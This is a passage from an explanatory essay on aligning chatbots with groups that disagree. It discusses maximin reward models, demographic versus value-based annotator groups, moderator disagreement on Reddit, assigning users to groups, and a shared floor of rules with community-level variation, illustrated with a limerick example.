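3. Retrain each reward model on its own annotators' comparisons, and repeat from step 2 until the assignments settle.
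4. Train the chatbot. At each round, find the group whose reward model gives the chatbot the lowest score, and adjust the chatbot to raise that score.

Leaving out the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, step 4 looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{u} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r_u(y)]$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model for group *u*. For the limerick, we can give each group 2 points for its first choice, 1 for its second and 0 for its third.

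| Reply | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Caveated | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The caveated answer wins, and everyone gets the same treatment. A random mix of replies can't do better, because groups 1 and 2 always get 2 points in total, so at least one of them gets 1 or less.

The table doesn't include the groups' sizes because maximin ignores them. Suppose one more person joins the 100 and forms a fourth group, ranking refusal first, the full answer second and the caveated answer last. The caveated answer now gives the new group 0 points, and the only policy that gives every group 1 point is to choose each of the three replies a third of the time. Adding one person has changed the policy from always giving the same reply to choosing one at random, so the result depends heavily on what the developer counts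 as a group.

To show the problem they wanted to solve, Chakraborty's team first used GPT-4 to play two groups of annotators with different tastes. With equal numbers from each group, an ordinary reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, the model's accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, worse than guessing.

They then compared the chatbots trained on these rewards with the original model, again using GPT-4 as the judge. For one pair of groups, the maximin chatbot won 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. A chatbot trained on the ten-to-one data won 55% and 45% of the time, respectively.

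This overstates the benefit of maximin, because its training data seem to have included equal numbers from both groups. An ordinary chatbot trained on equal numbers scored 56% and 52%. Across three pairs of groups, the second group's gain over that fairer baseline was 2 to 8 points. With only 50 prompts in the test, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

*MPO* (2025) relates maximin to the simpler method of averaging the groups' rewards with fixed weights. If the weights instead always shift to make the average as low as possible, the result is maximin. A developer who thinks group size should have some influence could therefore limit how far the weights shift.

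### Grouping by demographics or by values

Separate models help only if the groups predict people's verdicts. In the variation of the limerick example where half of the 40 believers and a third of the 60 others want a refusal, the believers split 20–20 and the others favour allowing the limerick 40–20. One model for believers and another for everyone else would give 60 people the verdict they wanted, the same number as a single majority vote.

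In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) compared demographic groups with groups based on values. They formed the value groups by clustering the reasons attached to each verdict or by matching each verdict to one of ten universal values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. For example, a verdict based on care might support waking a boyfriend who sleeps too long, while one based on autonomy might oppose it.

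Their model learns a separate adjustment for each group. They also train it to be *calibrated* within each group, meaning that when it gives some of a group's verdicts a 70% chance of being "oppose", about 70% of them should be "oppose".

To see how well the groups explain disagreement, Parappan and Henao measured the entropy *H* of the verdicts on each item, which is zero when everyone agrees. They then calculated the share that disappears once the groups *s* are known:

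$$\frac{H(\text{verdicts}) - H(\text{verdicts} \mid s)}{H(\text{verdicts})}$$

| Groups based on | Material judged | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Chatbot conversations | 2% |
| Gender, ethnicity, age, location and education | Chatbot conversations | 51% |
| Gender | AI-generated images | 8% |
| Gender, ethnicity and age | AI-generated images | 92% |
| Stated reasons | Everyday moral situations | 85–97% |
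| Schwartz's values | Everyday moral situations | 87–99% |

Values seem to do best in the table, but the rows use different material, and small groups score better on the measure. A group with only one verdict has no disagreement within it, so that verdict counts as fully explained. The moral situations have only about seven verdicts each, spread over as many as ten values. The five traits in the second row can combine in 120 ways, but only 60 people judged each conversation. Small groups may also be why combined traits did so well on the images.

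Reasons also have a built-in advantage because they come with the verdict the model has to predict. Someone who says a joke "insults believers" has almost said they would refuse it.

Replacing the groups with random ones made the model's predictions clearly worse, so the groups do contain real information. The 2% for gender fits the small differences between demographic groups that Wang and colleagues found, and the modest effect on toxicity when Ali and colleagues trained models on women's ratings instead of men's. Values probably predict verdicts better than single demographic traits do, but a fair test would compare the two on the same people and cases, with groups of the same size.

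Grouping verdicts by their reasons also avoids assigning each person to one fixed group. A person can be in group 1 on religious jokes and in a more permissive group on medical advice.

### Outvoted inside the community

A community's model can leave out the views of dissenting members, just as a common model leaves out the views of minorities. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each subreddit as having one set of preferences, because Reddit doesn't publish individual votes.

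Even a community's moderators often disagree about its norms. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 mostly political or controversial subreddits. About one in seven belonged to a case where moderators had made conflicting decisions. Almost half of these involved a bot, so disputes between humans alone accounted for about 7% of all actions. When one human reversed another, the one whose decision stood had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. A classifier trained on the final decisions would therefore learn the views of senior moderators, which may differ from those of most members.

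The developer could give the dissenters their own model. If 20 of the 40 believers split off, the standard error for each half rises to about 11 points on an evenly divided question. A shared model that takes the group's name as input can partly offset this by learning from the other groups, but the replies a small group gets then depend more on what those groups think.

### Deciding who belongs

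A forum's rules apply to whatever anyone posts there, so community membership mostly depends on where someone posts. A chatbot has no such boundary, so somebody has to decide which model each user gets.

Parappan and Henao suggest asking users for their reasons, letting them pick from a list of values or, where ethical, using their demographic traits. Letting users pick their values respects how they see themselves, but it makes refusals easy to avoid, because a group 1 user who is refused can select group 2's values and ask again.

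The developer could instead infer membership from past conversations. Users couldn't switch so easily, but the developer would be guessing at something as private as their religion. Kumar and colleagues warn that even linking preferences to subreddits could expose people's beliefs and interests.

A wrong guess about the community also makes the replies worse, though perhaps only slightly. When Kumar's team gave their model the name of a random subreddit on the same broad subject, GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers to those produced with the correct name in 41–48% of comparisons.

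### Harm to outsiders and hardened views

The 100% agreement on the limerick covers only whether people agree with the reply they themselves receive, but the 40 people in group 1 object to such limericks no matter who asks for them. Under separate models, the chatbot writes them for the other 60, who can post them where believers will see them. If we count people as satisfied only when the whole policy matches their view, group 1 is no better off than under majority vote.

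The risk is greater with communities that want to harm others. Feng and colleagues warn that hateful fringe groups might also seek better representation, and that someone could train a community model on hateful posts and add it to the system. They say developers should check that no community model is built for malicious purposes. This check would catch a model designed for harassment, but not one built in good faith for a community whose ordinary humour demeans outsiders.

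Separate models might also make people's views more extreme. Kumar and colleagues worry that a model tuned to one community could reinforce its stereotypes and leave out dissenting views. They recommend combining such tuning with replies that present several views, much as the summarising option in *Modular Pluralism* does. Neither project measured whether people's opinions changed, so the size of this risk is unknown. The effect may be larger for a general chatbot than on Reddit, where people already spend time in like-minded communities, because chatbot users might assume that everyone gets the same answer.

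### Common rules with local variation

A compromise is to apply a minimum set of rules to everyone and let communities differ beyond it. Reddit already works roughly this way. *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026) describes norms that moderators enforce across most of the site, norms shared by a group of subreddits, and norms specific to a single subreddit. Crossmod, a moderation tool based on this finding, has eight classifiers for site-wide norms and 100 for individual subreddits, but none for norms shared by a group of subreddits.

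OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar structure, since users can override many of its defaults but not its strictest rules.

The floor may also be easier to automate. The same Reddit study cites recent evidence that language models struggle to enforce a community's own rules beyond violations every community would recognise. A general-purpose model could therefore enforce the floor, while models trained on local decisions handle the rest.

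In the limerick case, all 100 people would refuse a joke that is plainly cruel and aimed at believers, so the floor can forbid such jokes without overruling anyone. The original limerick is harder to place because the 60 are overruled if the floor forbids it, and the 40 still see the chatbot writing it for others if each group decides for itself.

If every community had to agree to the floor, one hateful community could veto any common rule. If nine in ten communities are enough, the developer is counting votes again and has to decide whether a forum with a thousand members counts as much as one with a million. The developer could instead apply common rules whenever a reply is likely to harm people outside the user's community. That would protect outsiders even when most communities didn't care about them, but communities would still disagree about whether a limerick about someone's clothes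 is harmful.
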